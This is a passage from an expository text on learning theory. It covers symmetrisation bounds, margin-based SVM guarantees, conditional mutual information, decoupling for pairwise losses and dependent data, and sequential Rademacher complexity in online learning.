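Leave-one-out arguments also work with noisy labels, and here random signs return. Fix n labelled points on which the best hypothesis in the class makes k mistakes. To predict a hidden label, choose a random subset T of the other points by tossing a fair coin for each, find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on T, and use its prediction. If we toss a coin for the hidden point too, its expected number of leave-one-out mistakes is twice the expected number of mistakes outside T, because each point is outside T half the time. That equals

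2 E(mistakes in T) + 2 E(mistakes outside T − mistakes in T).

The first term is at most k, since the best hypothesis overall makes k/2 mistakes in T on average and the fitted hypothesis makes no more than that. The second term is a sum of the mistakes with random signs, so it is at most 2n Rad_S(L). Dividing by n shows that the average number of leave-one-out mistakes per point is at most the lowest training error in the class plus twice the Rademacher complexity. For thresholds with a lowest training error of 0.08, this bound is 0.096.

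Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, use this subset argument to direct the edges of the graph of all 2ⁿ labellings, whether or not the class can produce them. Controlling the signed sums on every subset of points lets them improve the number of mistakes to

k + 120 √(dk) + 7,202 d.

The coefficient of k is exactly 1, while an earlier bound by Long had a larger constant there, which leaves an excess error that more data cannot remove. Voting over prefixes then gives a learner whose risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class, L*, by at most a constant times

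√( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, so the result settles a long-standing question about the best possible rate. But the constant is 7 × 10⁸, so for thresholds with L* = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 10¹⁷ observations.

Gao and Qian prove the counterpart for a learner that must copy the prediction of one of M experts, with real-valued labels and a loss between 0 and B. If the best expert has average loss L on the sample, the learner's leave-one-out loss exceeds L by at most 32,768 times √(BL ln M/n) + B ln M/n. Again, only the constant can be improved.

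### Several ghost observations at once

Hiding ℓ observations at once gives the ℓ-th moment of the risk, which bounds the probability of a large risk much better than the mean obtained by hiding one. *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) uses this to prove a high-probability guarantee for a single run of a standard algorithm, with no voting.

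The algorithm is the hard-margin support vector machine without an intercept. Inputs are vectors x, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and labels y are 1 or −1. The algorithm finds the shortest vector u with y(u·x) ≥ 1 for every training observation, and predicts the sign of u·x. The margin γ, the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest training input, equals 1/‖u‖. Let r be the length of the longest training input, and let K = r²/γ². Then with probability at least 1 − δ, either no such u exists or

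R(u) ≤ (648/n) ( K + ln(1/δ) ).

**The identity.** Let Q be the probability that a new observation is misclassified and no longer than r. Draw n + ℓ observations and train on the first n. Given the training sample, all ℓ ghost observations are misclassified and within the radius with probability Q^ℓ. Every other choice of ℓ ghost observations from the pool has the same overall probability of failing in this way, so for any fixed κ ≥ 1

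E[ Q^ℓ ; K ≤ κ ] = E(number of bad sets) / C(n + ℓ, ℓ).

The left-hand side counts only training samples that can be separated with K ≤ κ. A set of ℓ pooled observations is bad if the machine trained on the other n misclassifies all ℓ, all ℓ lie within that machine's training radius, and the machine's K is at most κ. With ℓ = 1, this is the leave-one-out identity for mistakes that meet these radius and K conditions.

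Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that any pool has at most exp(8κ + 2ℓ) bad sets, in any number of dimensions. Under the radius condition, the longest input in the pool is among the retained observations, so all the machines share the same r and we can rescale every input to length at most 1. Each observation the machine trained on has y(u·x) ≥ 1, and each one in the bad set has y(u·x) ≤ 0, so different bad sets produce different vectors u.

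To bound the number of bad sets, we can pick one at random and reveal whether it contains each observation, one at a time. The total information revealed is the logarithm of the number of bad sets. Each u is a combination of retained inputs (with signs given by their labels) whose non-negative weights add up to ‖u‖², which is at most κ after rescaling. This limits how widely the possible vectors can be spread and guarantees that, as long as some spread remains, there is an observation whose status reduces it by enough to account for the information revealed. The 2ℓ in the exponent accounts separately for observations that are more likely than not to be in the bad set. An exponent of order κ + ℓ is unavoidable, because if the pool consists of κ + ℓ perpendicular unit vectors, every set of ℓ is bad.

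**Markov's inequality.** Since C(n + ℓ, ℓ) ≥ (n/ℓ)^ℓ, the identity and the count give

P( K ≤ κ and Q > e³ℓ/n ) ≤ exp(8κ + 2ℓ) (ℓ/n)^ℓ / (e³ℓ/n)^ℓ = exp(8κ − ℓ).

Taking ℓ to be 8κ + ln(1/η), rounded up, makes this at most η. Suppose we had decided in advance to consider only κ = 4, which means a margin of at least half the radius. For n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, ℓ is 35 and the bound on Q is 20.09 × 35/10,000 = 0.070. Keeping the exact binomial coefficient would lower the bound to 0.028.

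**The constant.** K depends on the sample, so we apply the inequality for every whole number κ = 1, 2, 3, … with η = δ/2^(κ+1). These failure probabilities add up to δ/2. The value we need is K rounded up, which is at most 2K because K ≥ 1, and the corresponding ℓ is at most 19(K + ln(2/δ)). New inputs longer than r need a separate bound. Their total probability exceeds t with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, so it is at most ln(2/δ)/n except with probability δ/2. Adding the two parts gives

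R(u) ≤ (19e³ + 1)(K + ln(2/δ))/n,

and absorbing ln 2 into the constant multiplies it by 1 + ln 2, for a total just under 648.

With K = 4 and n = 10,000 the final bound is 0.45, so most of the loss comes from rounding and from not knowing K in advance. The Rademacher bound for linear predictors gives 0.052 in the same case, if we fix the margin beforehand and know that no input is longer than the radius. But the Rademacher bound shrinks like √(K/n), while the new bound shrinks like K/n. With a million observations and κ = 4 fixed, the Rademacher bound is 0.0052 and the new bound is 0.0007.

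### How much the output reveals

For many algorithms, nobody knows how to count bad sets. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) replaces the count with a measure of information that is defined for any algorithm. 2n observations are arranged in n pairs, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which observation goes into training and which becomes its ghost. The measure is how much the algorithm's output reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all 2n observations.

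The coins are Rademacher signs σ₁, …, σₙ. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the output and the signs and the distribution they would have if independent, averaged over pools. It is 0 if the output does not depend on the training data. It can't exceed the information in n coin tosses, which is n ln 2, or about 6,931 for n = 10,000. An algorithm that reveals k of its training observations and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2. Conditioning on the pool leaves only one unknown bit per observation, whereas the unconditional mutual information between output and data can be infinite, because a single real number can hold unlimited information.

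For a loss between 0 and 1, CMI limits the expected gap between population and empirical risk:

| E R(h_S) − E R_S(h_S) | ≤ √( 2 CMI / n ).

For the proof, fix the pool, and let Dᵢ(h) be the loss of h on the second observation of pair i minus its loss on the first. With σᵢ = 1 when the first observation is the training one, the ghost error minus the training error is

G(h, σ) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ Dᵢ(h).

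The ghost sample is independent of h_S, so the mean of G(h_S, σ) over everything is the expected gap. The difficulty is that h_S depends on the signs. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality handles this by comparing σ with a fresh set of signs σ* that is independent of h_S. For every λ > 0,

λ E G(h_S, σ) ≤ I + ln E exp( λ G(h_S, σ*) ),

where I is the mutual information between h_S and σ for this pool. With fresh signs and h_S held fixed, G is an average of n independent terms with mean zero between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the last expectation by exp(λ²/(2n)). Dividing by λ and averaging over pools gives

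E R(h_S) − E R_S(h_S) ≤ CMI/λ + λ/(2n),

and λ = √(2n CMI) makes the right-hand side √(2 CMI/n). The same argument with −G gives the other direction.

For a VC class, we can bound CMI by counting labellings of the pooled sample, as before. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that some empirical risk minimiser has CMI at most d ln n + 2. It breaks ties between equally good hypotheses by a fixed ranking, so it has at most one possible output for each labelling of the pool. The number of possible outputs is therefore at most the growth function at 2n, and CMI is at most the logarithm of that number.

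The learner that puts its cut-off at the largest training result labelled 1 does better still when the labels are noise-free. The largest such result in the pool is in the training half with probability 1/2. If it isn't, the next largest usually has the same chance, and so on. The cut-off therefore carries at most 2 ln 2 nats of information, however large n is.

| Algorithm, with n = 10,000 | Limit on CMI | Limit on the expected gap |
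|---|---|---|
| Noise-free thresholds, cut-off at the largest 1 | 1.39 | 0.017 |
| Thresholds, ties broken by a fixed ranking | 11.2 | 0.047 |
| VC dimension 10, ties broken by a fixed ranking | 94.1 | 0.137 |
| Differentially private with parameter 0.1 | 50 | 0.100 |
| Memorising rule | 6,931 | 1.18 |

Differential privacy with parameter 0.1 means that changing one training observation changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^0.1. For thresholds with noisy labels, random signs bounded the mean of the largest gap over the whole class by 0.016, so CMI gives no better bound there. A second bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou is more suitable for the noise-free case. It limits the expected risk to twice the expected training error plus 3 CMI/n, which is 0.0004 for the learner in the first row, compared with 0.0001 from the leave-one-out argument.

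### Where information bounds fail

CMI counts all the information the output contains about the training sample, including information that has no effect on predictions. Suppose all cut-offs between 5.2 and 5.3 predict equally well. An algorithm could choose one whose later digits encode the entire training sample, and its CMI would be close to the maximum. One remedy, evaluated CMI, counts only the information in the losses on the 2n observations.

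CMI is also an average, so it can be small even for an algorithm that occasionally fails badly. An algorithm that ignores the data with probability 0.999 and memorises them with probability 0.001 has a CMI of 6.9, less than the 11.2 in the table. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the mean squared gap by (3 CMI + 2)/n. For the thresholds with a CMI of 11.2, Markov's inequality then gives a gap of at most 0.27 with probability 0.95, compared with 0.028 from random signs and McDiarmid's inequality.

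A more serious failure occurs in stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner chooses a vector θ to minimise the expected value of a convex loss. Suppose the data are unit vectors z whose d coordinates are independent random signs divided by √d, and the loss is ‖θ‖²/2 − θ·z. The empirical risk minimiser is then the average of the n training vectors. When n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, the inner product of this average with a training vector is about 0.0001 and with a ghost vector about 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The average can therefore be used to identify the training vector in each pair almost perfectly, and CMI is close to its maximum of 6,931. The loss has a range of length 2 on the unit ball, so the information bound is 2.4, while the true expected gap is 0.0001.

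*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) recounts several results that make it less likely that a cleverer algorithm could be just as accurate and reveal less about its training data. Attias and colleagues (2024) proved that, for some convex problems, every learner that reaches accuracy ε with high probability has a CMI of order at least 1/ε², which is also the order of the sample size it needs. Voitovych and colleagues (2025) showed that one can identify a constant fraction of the training points from the output of any sufficiently accurate learner. These results concern information in θ, so they left open whether the losses could contain much less. Haghifam and colleagues (2023) had already shown that, for gradient descent on one problem, bounds based on evaluated CMI do not shrink to zero either.

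Yueksel closes most of that gap by studying the smallest of the usual quantities, the information in the difference between the two losses of each pair. The theorem covers linear predictors in the unit ball with a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss, with or without a suitable regulariser, when the dimension is at least a constant times n. Suppose a learner has expected excess risk at most ε on every distribution in a certain family, and its sample size is of the smallest order that makes this possible. Then on some distribution in the family, its loss differences reveal on the order of n bits. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the differences reduces this only to order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²), so noise with τ = ε still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

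The theorem must require accuracy on the whole family, because a learner that always outputs the best θ for one distribution is perfectly accurate on that distribution and reveals nothing about the training data. The theorem also gives only orders of magnitude. In the simplest case, the constants in its lower and upper bounds are about 0.0004 and 6.9.

For these problems, information bounds that scale with the range of the loss stay above a constant for every accurate learner. Symmetrisation with the contraction principle bounds the gap of every learner in the unit ball by 4L/√n, where L limits the slope of the loss. The information bounds fail because they allow for loss differences as large as the full range, while typical differences are only of order ε. Yueksel shows that dividing by the mean square of the differences instead restores the right order, on average over the family. But the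 root-mean-square difference already bounds the gap at that order, and computing it involves no information term.

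## Decoupling: losses on pairs and data that depend on the past

The swapping step relies on independence. Exchanging the i-th training observation with its ghost reverses the sign of one term in a sum of n and leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged. The first property fails when an observation appears in many terms, as with losses on pairs, and the second fails when later observations depend on earlier ones. The usual remedy is decoupling, which replaces the affected terms with terms built from independent copies.

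### Independent observations from different distributions

Observations that are independent but not identically distributed need no decoupling. Suppose one laboratory supplied the first 5,000 blood test results and another, whose machine reads slightly higher, supplied the rest. Let R̄(h) be the average of the expected losses of h on the 10,000 observations. If each ghost observation has the same distribution as its own partner, the four steps that bounded the average deviation go through unchanged and give

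E sup (R̄(h) − R_S(h)) ≤ 2 E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ).

Neither McDiarmid's inequality nor the bound on the complexity of thresholds needs identical distributions, so the one-sided bound for thresholds stays at 0.028.

Drawing every ghost observation from the 50–50 mixture of the two laboratories would be a mistake. It gives each hypothesis the right expected error, but swapping a pair with its ghost does not preserve the joint distribution. For example, a hypothesis that is always right on results from the first laboratory and always wrong on results from the second has a training error of exactly 1/2 on every sample. Swapping one pair with a ghost from the mixture can change that error to 0.5001, which no original sample could produce.

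The guarantee also covers only the average risk over these two laboratories. A cut-off with a training error of 0.08 has an average risk of at most 0.108, but its risk could be 0 in one laboratory and 0.216 in the other. The guarantee does not apply to patients from a third laboratory.

### When one observation appears in many terms

A ranking rule takes two observations and predicts which has the larger label, such as which of two documents is more relevant to a search. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) estimate the risk of such a rule by the proportion of training pairs it puts in the wrong order. This proportion is a U-statistic because it is an average over all pairs from the sample.

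We can adapt the running example to pairs by predicting that two patients have the same diagnosis if their blood test results differ by at most a. The four patients from before have results 3, 4, 6 and 7 and diagnoses 1, 1, 0 and 1, and we set a = 2.

| Pair of results | Prediction | Correct? | The only pair with no patient in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | same | yes | 6 and 7 |
| 3 and 6 | different | yes | 4 and 7 |
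| 3 and 7 | different | no | 4 and 6 |
| 4 and 6 | same | no | 3 and 7 |
| 4 and 7 | different | no | 3 and 6 |
| 6 and 7 | same | no | 3 and 4 |

Four of the six predictions are wrong, and three of those four involve the patient with result 7. Swapping that patient for a ghost changes half the terms. With 10,000 patients there are 49,995,000 pairs, and each patient belongs to 9,999 of them.

Random signs fail for the same reason. If ℓ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the loss on a pair and we swap only patient i, the difference ℓ(zᵢ′, zⱼ′) − ℓ(zᵢ, zⱼ) becomes ℓ(zᵢ, zⱼ′) − ℓ(zᵢ′, zⱼ), which is not its negative. Swapping both patients reverses the sign, but it also changes the differences for every other pair that contains either of them, so we can't give each pair its own sign.

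### Replacing the second argument by a copy

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, let X̃₁, …, X̃ₙ be an independent copy of the whole sequence, and let fᵢⱼ be any functions of two arguments. The decoupling theorem of de la Peña and Montgomery-Smith, in *Bounds on the tail probability of U-statistics and quadratic forms*, states that for every t > 0

P( |Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)| ≥ t ) ≤ C P( C |Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, X̃ⱼ)| ≥ t ),

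where both sums run over i ≠ j. The constant C does not depend on n, on the functions or on the distributions, which may differ from one Xᵢ to the next.

If we hold the copies X̃ⱼ fixed and group the terms by Xᵢ, the sum on the right splits into n conditionally independent groups, one for each Xᵢ. We can then symmetrise it in the ordinary way, with one sign per observation. For four patients, the twelve ordered pairs fall into four groups of three. The theorem also covers a supremum over a finite list of hypotheses, because the values of fᵢⱼ may be vectors. We give the vector one entry per hypothesis and measure its length by the largest absolute entry.

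The proof uses swaps again. Let U be the original sum, Ũ the same sum computed from the copies, and D the decoupled sum. Let D′ be D with the two sequences exchanged, so D′ has the same distribution as D.

We first replace U by U + Ũ. If U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent with the distribution of U, then 2U₁ = (U₁ + U₂) + (U₁ + U₃) − (U₂ + U₃). So whenever |U₁| ≥ t, at least one of the three brackets has absolute value 2t/3 or more, which gives

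P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 3 P(|U + Ũ| ≥ 2t/3).

Let T = U + Ũ + D + D′. Since U + Ũ = T − D − D′, and D and D′ are already decoupled, only T remains to be bounded. Independently for each i, we swap Xᵢ with X̃ᵢ with probability 1/2. For i ≠ j, the term fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, X̃ⱼ) is then equally likely to become any of the four combinations of original and copy. With both sequences held fixed, the mean of D over the random swaps is therefore T/4.

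After the swaps, D is a constant plus a sum of products of at most two random signs. De la Peña and Montgomery-Smith show that the absolute value of such a sum is at least that of its mean with probability at least 1/c, where c is a universal constant. So whenever |T| ≥ t, the swapped D has absolute value at least t/4 with conditional probability at least 1/c. The swaps do not change the joint distribution, so P(|T| ≥ t) ≤ c P(4|D| ≥ t).

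If the functions are symmetric (fᵢⱼ(x, y) = fⱼᵢ(y, x)), the inequality also holds in the other direction, so decoupling loses only constant factors. In *Decoupling Inequalities for the Tail Probabilities of Multivariate U-statistics*, de la Peña and Montgomery-Smith extend both results to losses on k observations, with constants that depend only on k. The standard reference is the 1999 book by de la Peña and Giné, *Decoupling: from Dependence to Independence*. *Tail behaviour of multiple random integrals and U-statistics* applies the theorem in the order described here, first decoupling and then inserting signs.

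The two papers do not give C a numerical value, so the theorem cannot by itself produce a figure to set beside 0.028.

### Averaging over disjoint pairs

A simpler method does give explicit constants. Four patients can form two disjoint pairs in three ways. In the example, the error rates for these three pairings are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Their average is 2/3, which is also the error rate over all six pairs.

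The same identity holds for any n. Let m be n/2, rounded down. The average over all pairs equals the average, over all permutations of the sample, of the error rate on m disjoint pairs. For any one permutation, the m pairs are independent observations from one distribution. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, and every permutation gives the same distribution. So by Jensen's inequality, for any convex, non-decreasing function ψ,

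E ψ( sup (R(h) − U_S(h)) ) ≤ E ψ( sup (R(h) − R_m(h)) ),

where U_S(h) is the error rate on all pairs and R_m(h) the error rate on m disjoint ones. This is a lemma in the appendix of Clémençon and colleagues, and the right-hand side is an ordinary symmetrisation problem with m observations.

Taking ψ(x) = exp(λx) and bounding the right-hand side as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

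R(h) ≤ U_S(h) + 2 Rad_m(L) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The pair classifiers in the example threshold a single number, the distance between two results. With m = 5,000 their complexity is at most 0.0113, so for δ = 0.05 the bound is 2 × 0.0113 + 0.0173 = 0.040. This is √2 times 0.028 because the sample size is halved.

As Clémençon and colleagues point out, the same bound would hold for a learner that discarded all but 5,000 disjoint pairs. Discarding the rest can be very wasteful. Suppose diagnoses are fair coin flips and the hypothesis predicts that any two patients have the same diagnosis, so its risk is 1/2. The standard deviation of the error rate is 0.0071 on 5,000 disjoint pairs and 0.00007 on all 49,995,000 pairs, a hundred times smaller.

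Hoeffding's decomposition explains the difference. It splits U_S(h) − R(h) into twice an average of n terms, each depending on one observation, and a remainder whose terms have mean zero whenever we hold either of their two observations fixed. The remainder has variance of order 1/n² and is the only part present in the coin-flip example. Controlling it for a whole class requires products of random signs, which decoupling helps to handle. Clémençon and colleagues use this approach to prove rates faster than 1/√n when the variance of the first part is small for rules close to the best one.

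The disjoint-group argument gives weaker guarantees as the groups get larger. In contrastive learning, a model learns to place an example near another of the same class and far from k examples of other classes. In practice, these tuples reuse a fixed pool of N labelled examples, which contains only about N/k disjoint tuples. Most earlier theory assumed independent tuples, according to Nong and Ledent (2026) in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*. Their previous analysis allowed for reuse, but the sample it required grew in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of the rarest class. With 1,000 classes, the rarest of which has probability 1/100,000, that factor is 100,000. The new analysis reduces it to the larger of k and the number of classes, which is 1,000 here if k is smaller. A different estimator reduces it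 to about k, provided that k examples drawn at random are unlikely to include one from the class they are meant to exclude.

### Time series: independent blocks

Now suppose each observation repeats the previous one with probability 1/2 and is otherwise a fresh draw. Each observation still has the usual distribution, but consecutive observations are often identical.

Giving each observation its own random sign now underestimates the fluctuations. In the extreme case where all 10,000 observations are copies of the first, every training error is 0 or 1, but the average of 10,000 independently signed losses seldom exceeds 0.02. *Symmetrization for high dimensional dependent random variables* (Hill, 2025) describes the general problem. Subtracting an independent copy of the whole series makes each difference symmetric, but multiplying the differences by separate signs changes their joint distribution.

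The blocking method, which Yu used in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994), restores independence approximately. It cuts the series into 2μ blocks of length a, so that n = 2μa, and uses only the odd-numbered blocks. A full block separates each odd block from the next, so the odd blocks are nearly independent if the dependence between observations weakens quickly as the time between them grows.

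The mixing coefficient β(a) measures how strongly the data from a steps ahead onwards depend on the past. For each possible past, we compare the distribution of these later data given that past with their distribution when we know nothing about the past, and take the largest difference in the probability of any event. Averaging these differences over pasts gives β(a). In the example, β(a) = 2^(−a) when the fresh draws are continuous, because the future depends on the past only if none of the next a steps brings a fresh draw.

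We now replace the odd blocks one at a time with independent blocks that have the same distributions. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most β(a), so the μ − 1 replacements needed to make all μ blocks independent change it by at most (μ − 1)β(a) in total. We can then give each block a ghost block and swap whole blocks.

For a stationary series, one whose distribution does not change over time, this gives a bound as follows. The training error is the average of the error rates on the odd and even blocks, so if it is more than ε too low, at least one of those two rates is. We apply the replacement to both halves, at a total cost of 2(μ − 1)β(a). Within a half, we can take the first observation of every block, then the second of every block, and so on. Each of these a subsamples contains μ independent observations, and we average over them as we did over pairings. Changing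 one block changes the error rate of the half by at most 1/μ. So with probability at least 1 − δ no training error is too low by more than

ε = 2 Rad_μ(L) + √( ln(2/δ′) / 2μ ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

For thresholds with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β(a) = 2^(−a):

| Block length a | Independent blocks μ | Probability spent on mixing | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.97 | none |
| 20 | 250 | 0.0005 | 0.187 |
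| 50 | 100 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.295 |
| 100 | 50 | below 10⁻²⁸ | 0.418 |

Blocks of 10 are too short, because replacing them with independent blocks adds more than the total failure probability allowed. Making blocks longer than 20 only reduces their number. The best row gives about the same value as 250 independent observations (0.178), so the effective sample size is about 250.

Much of this loss comes from the blocking method. The training error of a single hypothesis on this series is about as noisy as on 3,333 independent observations. Blocking does worse because it needs gaps long enough to make all the blocks nearly independent at once. It then counts each block of 20 as a single observation, although the block contains about ten fresh draws. The method can fail completely for a series with a long memory. If β(a) were 1/a, we would need blocks of about 500, which would leave μ = 10 and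 an ε of 1.

Hill keeps the original blocks, multiplies each block's sum by its own random multiplier, and adds a remainder for the dependence between blocks. The result covers a finite list of averages, which may be much longer than the sample. The remainder measures how far the largest average, with and without multipliers, is from the maximum of a matching Gaussian vector. It is zero for independent data with blocks of length one. Hill's formula for the mean of the largest deviation makes the remainder the sum of the two Gaussian approximation errors when losses are centred at zero and lie between −1 and 1. (A later remark in the paper multiplies this sum by 1/√n, but that factor does not follow from the formula.) The deviation is usually of order 1/√n, so with n = 10,000 the two errors together would have to be well below 0.01 for the bound to be useful.

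Losses on pairs can also involve data that depend on the past. Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour (2021), in *Three Rates of Convergence or Separation via U-Statistics in a Dependent Framework*, study pairs of observations from a Markov chain, a series in which the next state depends only on the current one. For the remainder in Hoeffding's decomposition they use a bound of order (ln n)/n, almost as good as for independent data. The bound requires the effect of the chain's starting point to fade quickly. It also requires one fixed distribution such that, from every state, the chain moves into any set with probability at most a constant times the probability of that set under the distribution. This second condition serves as the decoupling tool. The repeating series above violates it when the results are continuous. That series stays at its current value with probability 1/2, so the fixed distribution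 would have to give positive probability to every real number, which is impossible.

### Data chosen in response to the past

In online learning, observations arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose each of them after seeing all that came before, including the learner's earlier predictions. There is no fixed population risk to estimate. The natural replacement compares each loss with its conditional mean given the past:

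E sup (1/n) Σ ( E[ℓ_h(z_t), given z₁, …, z_(t−1)] − ℓ_h(z_t) ).

*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) shows that the largest value of this quantity over all ways of generating the data bounds the regret of the best randomised learner. Regret is the learner's average loss minus that of the best hypothesis in hindsight.

The ghost sample becomes a tangent sequence. At each time t, given the actual past, we draw z_t′ from the same distribution as z_t and independently of it. This gives the right conditional means, but a swap can now change the past on which later draws depend. Suppose the second observation always repeats the first, so z₂ and z₂′ both equal z₁. If we swap z₁ with z₁′ and the two differ, the sequence becomes z₁′ followed by z₁, which the process could never have produced. *Online Learning* (2011) describes the past after such swaps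 as an interleaving of the original and tangent sequences.

The proof in Sridharan's thesis, *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012), avoids this problem by working backwards from the last round, where a swap is still harmless because no rounds come after it.

We use Jensen's inequality to replace the conditional means with losses on the tangent sequence, which leaves us to bound the mean of sup (1/n) Σ (ℓ_h(z_t′) − ℓ_h(z_t)). We then let the adversary choose the worst distribution in every round. In round n, with everything earlier held fixed, z_n and z_n′ are independent with the same distribution, so we can insert a random sign σ_n in front of their loss difference. We then replace the average over z_n and z_n′ with the worst pair of values. The resulting bound depends on the earlier rounds only through the sum of their loss differences, and no longer on which observations formed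 the actual past. Swapping z_(n−1) and z_(n−1)′ therefore only reverses the sign of one difference, so we can insert σ_(n−1) and continue back to round 1.

Splitting the supremum between the two sequences gives the usual factor of 2. The result is an alternation in which the adversary picks z₁, a coin decides σ₁, the adversary picks z₂ knowing σ₁, and so on. We can write down all of the adversary's choices in advance as a binary tree. The root holds z₁, its two children hold the choices of z₂ after σ₁ = −1 and σ₁ = +1, and each further level branches on the next sign. Let z_t(σ) be the label that we reach at level t by following the signs σ₁, …, σ_(t−1). The sequential Rademacher complexity is

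Rad_n^seq(L) = sup E sup (1/n) Σ σ_t ℓ_h(z_t(σ)),

where the outer supremum is over all trees of depth n and the inner one over hypotheses. The expected deviation is at most 2 Rad_n^seq(L), whatever process generates the data. If every node on a level has the same label, the signs have no influence on the data, and, as *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) notes, the definition reduces to ordinary Rademacher complexity.

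### Thresholds against an adversary

The sequential complexity of thresholds is 1/2 for every n, as large as for the class of all memorising rules, while their ordinary complexity is 0.0079 for n = 10,000. The sequential complexity is this large because the tree can carry out a binary search, starting at 0.5 and moving right after a sign of +1 and left after −1. If the first three signs are +1, −1 and +1, the inputs are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and any cut-off between 0.625 and 0.75 predicts 1, 0 and 1. Whatever the signs are, some threshold predicts 1 exactly where the sign is +1. Its signed sum is the number of positive signs, which is n/2 on average, and dividing by n gives 1/2.

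The symmetrisation bound does not cause this. If an adversary follows the tree and labels each input with a coin flip, any learner errs on about 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, even though in hindsight some cut-off labels every input correctly.

The Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension here. It is the depth of the deepest tree for which the class can match every sequence of signs. A set of points that the class shatters can be written as such a tree by putting the same point at every node of a level, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Rakhlin and colleagues show that for binary classification the total regret over n rounds is at least of order √(nd) and at most of order √(nd ln n), where d ≤ n is the Littlestone dimension.

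The adversary needs finer inputs each round, so the precision of the computer matters. With 2⁶⁴ possible thresholds, the binary search ends after 64 rounds, and the Littlestone dimension is 64. The sequential version of Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by √(ln N / 2n) = 0.047 and the average regret by 0.094. The dependence on the number of bits is real here, because the lower bound on regret grows with d, whereas for independent data it was an artefact of the union bound.

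Smoothing the hypotheses also helps. Rakhlin and colleagues replace the jump from 1 to 0 with a ramp of fixed slope. The resulting class is learnable against any adversary, because once the search has narrowed to an interval much shorter than the ramp, all the remaining hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) instead restricts the adversary, who must draw each observation from a distribution that is not too concentrated and so cannot aim at a tiny interval. The relevant complexity is then close to the ordinary one.

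For independent data, applying a 1-Lipschitz loss does not increase the complexity of the scores. The general sequential version of this result that Rakhlin and colleagues prove has an additional factor that grows like (ln n)^(3/2) and, including constants, is about 3,900 for n = 10,000. For convex losses, they avoid this factor by removing the loss during symmetrisation, before they introduce the tree.

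Two results from October 2026 extend this theory. In *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, Shao and Tao (2026) study how many prediction strategies are needed to imitate every hypothesis on every sequence when each strategy sees only the inputs so far. A classical construction does this exactly with C(n,0) + … + C(n,d) strategies, which is about 50 million for d = 2 and n = 10,000. Shao and Tao prove that (K/ε)^d strategies are enough, for an unspecified constant K, if each may disagree with its hypothesis on a fraction ε of the rounds. This number does not depend on n, which settles a question that Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues posed in 2021. A version for real-valued classes, with error measured by its root mean square, answers a similar question of Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari. Using this version in chaining removes the logarithm of n from the bound on sequential complexity.

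*High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (Anderson and Towsner, 2026) combines trees with functions of several arguments. For functions of pairs, two adversaries each choose n points one at a time. After each choice, a coin flip determines whether the point joins a subsample, and each adversary sees only their own coins. Anderson and Towsner prove that, for large n, the average of every function in the class over pairs from the two subsamples is close to its average over pairs from the points left out if and only if fixing either argument leaves a class of finite Littlestone dimension. The pair classifiers in the patient example fail this condition because fixing one patient leaves thresholds on the distance from that patient's result, and an adversary can run the same binary search on that distance.

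## Conditions that proofs leave unstated

All the proofs so far refer to the probability that some hypothesis in H has a large gap. If H is uncountable, this probability may not exist. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper explicitly assumes that it does, but Ben-David's *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) observes that much of the later literature doesn't mention the assumption. Without it, the theorem that a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence can be false.

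### When a supremum is not a random variable

A probability distribution assigns probabilities only to certain sets of outcomes, called measurable sets. Complements and countable unions of measurable sets are measurable. A random variable is a function X for which the event X > t is measurable for every number t.

The uniform deviation exceeds ε when at least one hypothesis in H has a gap above ε, so this event is a union of events, one for each hypothesis. Each of these events is measurable, but their union is only guaranteed to be measurable if H is countable. An uncountable union can fail to be measurable because every subset of the real line, including the non-measurable ones, is a union of single points.

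A ghost-sample proof can need measurability at several points:

- **Stating the guarantee.** "With probability at least 0.95, the uniform deviation is at most ε" requires the one-sample supremum to be a random variable.
- **Choosing the bad hypothesis.** As noted earlier, h₀ must be a measurable function of S unless the proof fixes S before choosing it.
- **Changing the order of averaging.** The two-sample lemma averages over S′ with S fixed, and then over S. Fubini's theorem identifies the result with a joint probability only if the two-sample event is measurable.
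- **Swapping.** Exchanging observations preserves the probability of every measurable event. It needn't preserve anything else.

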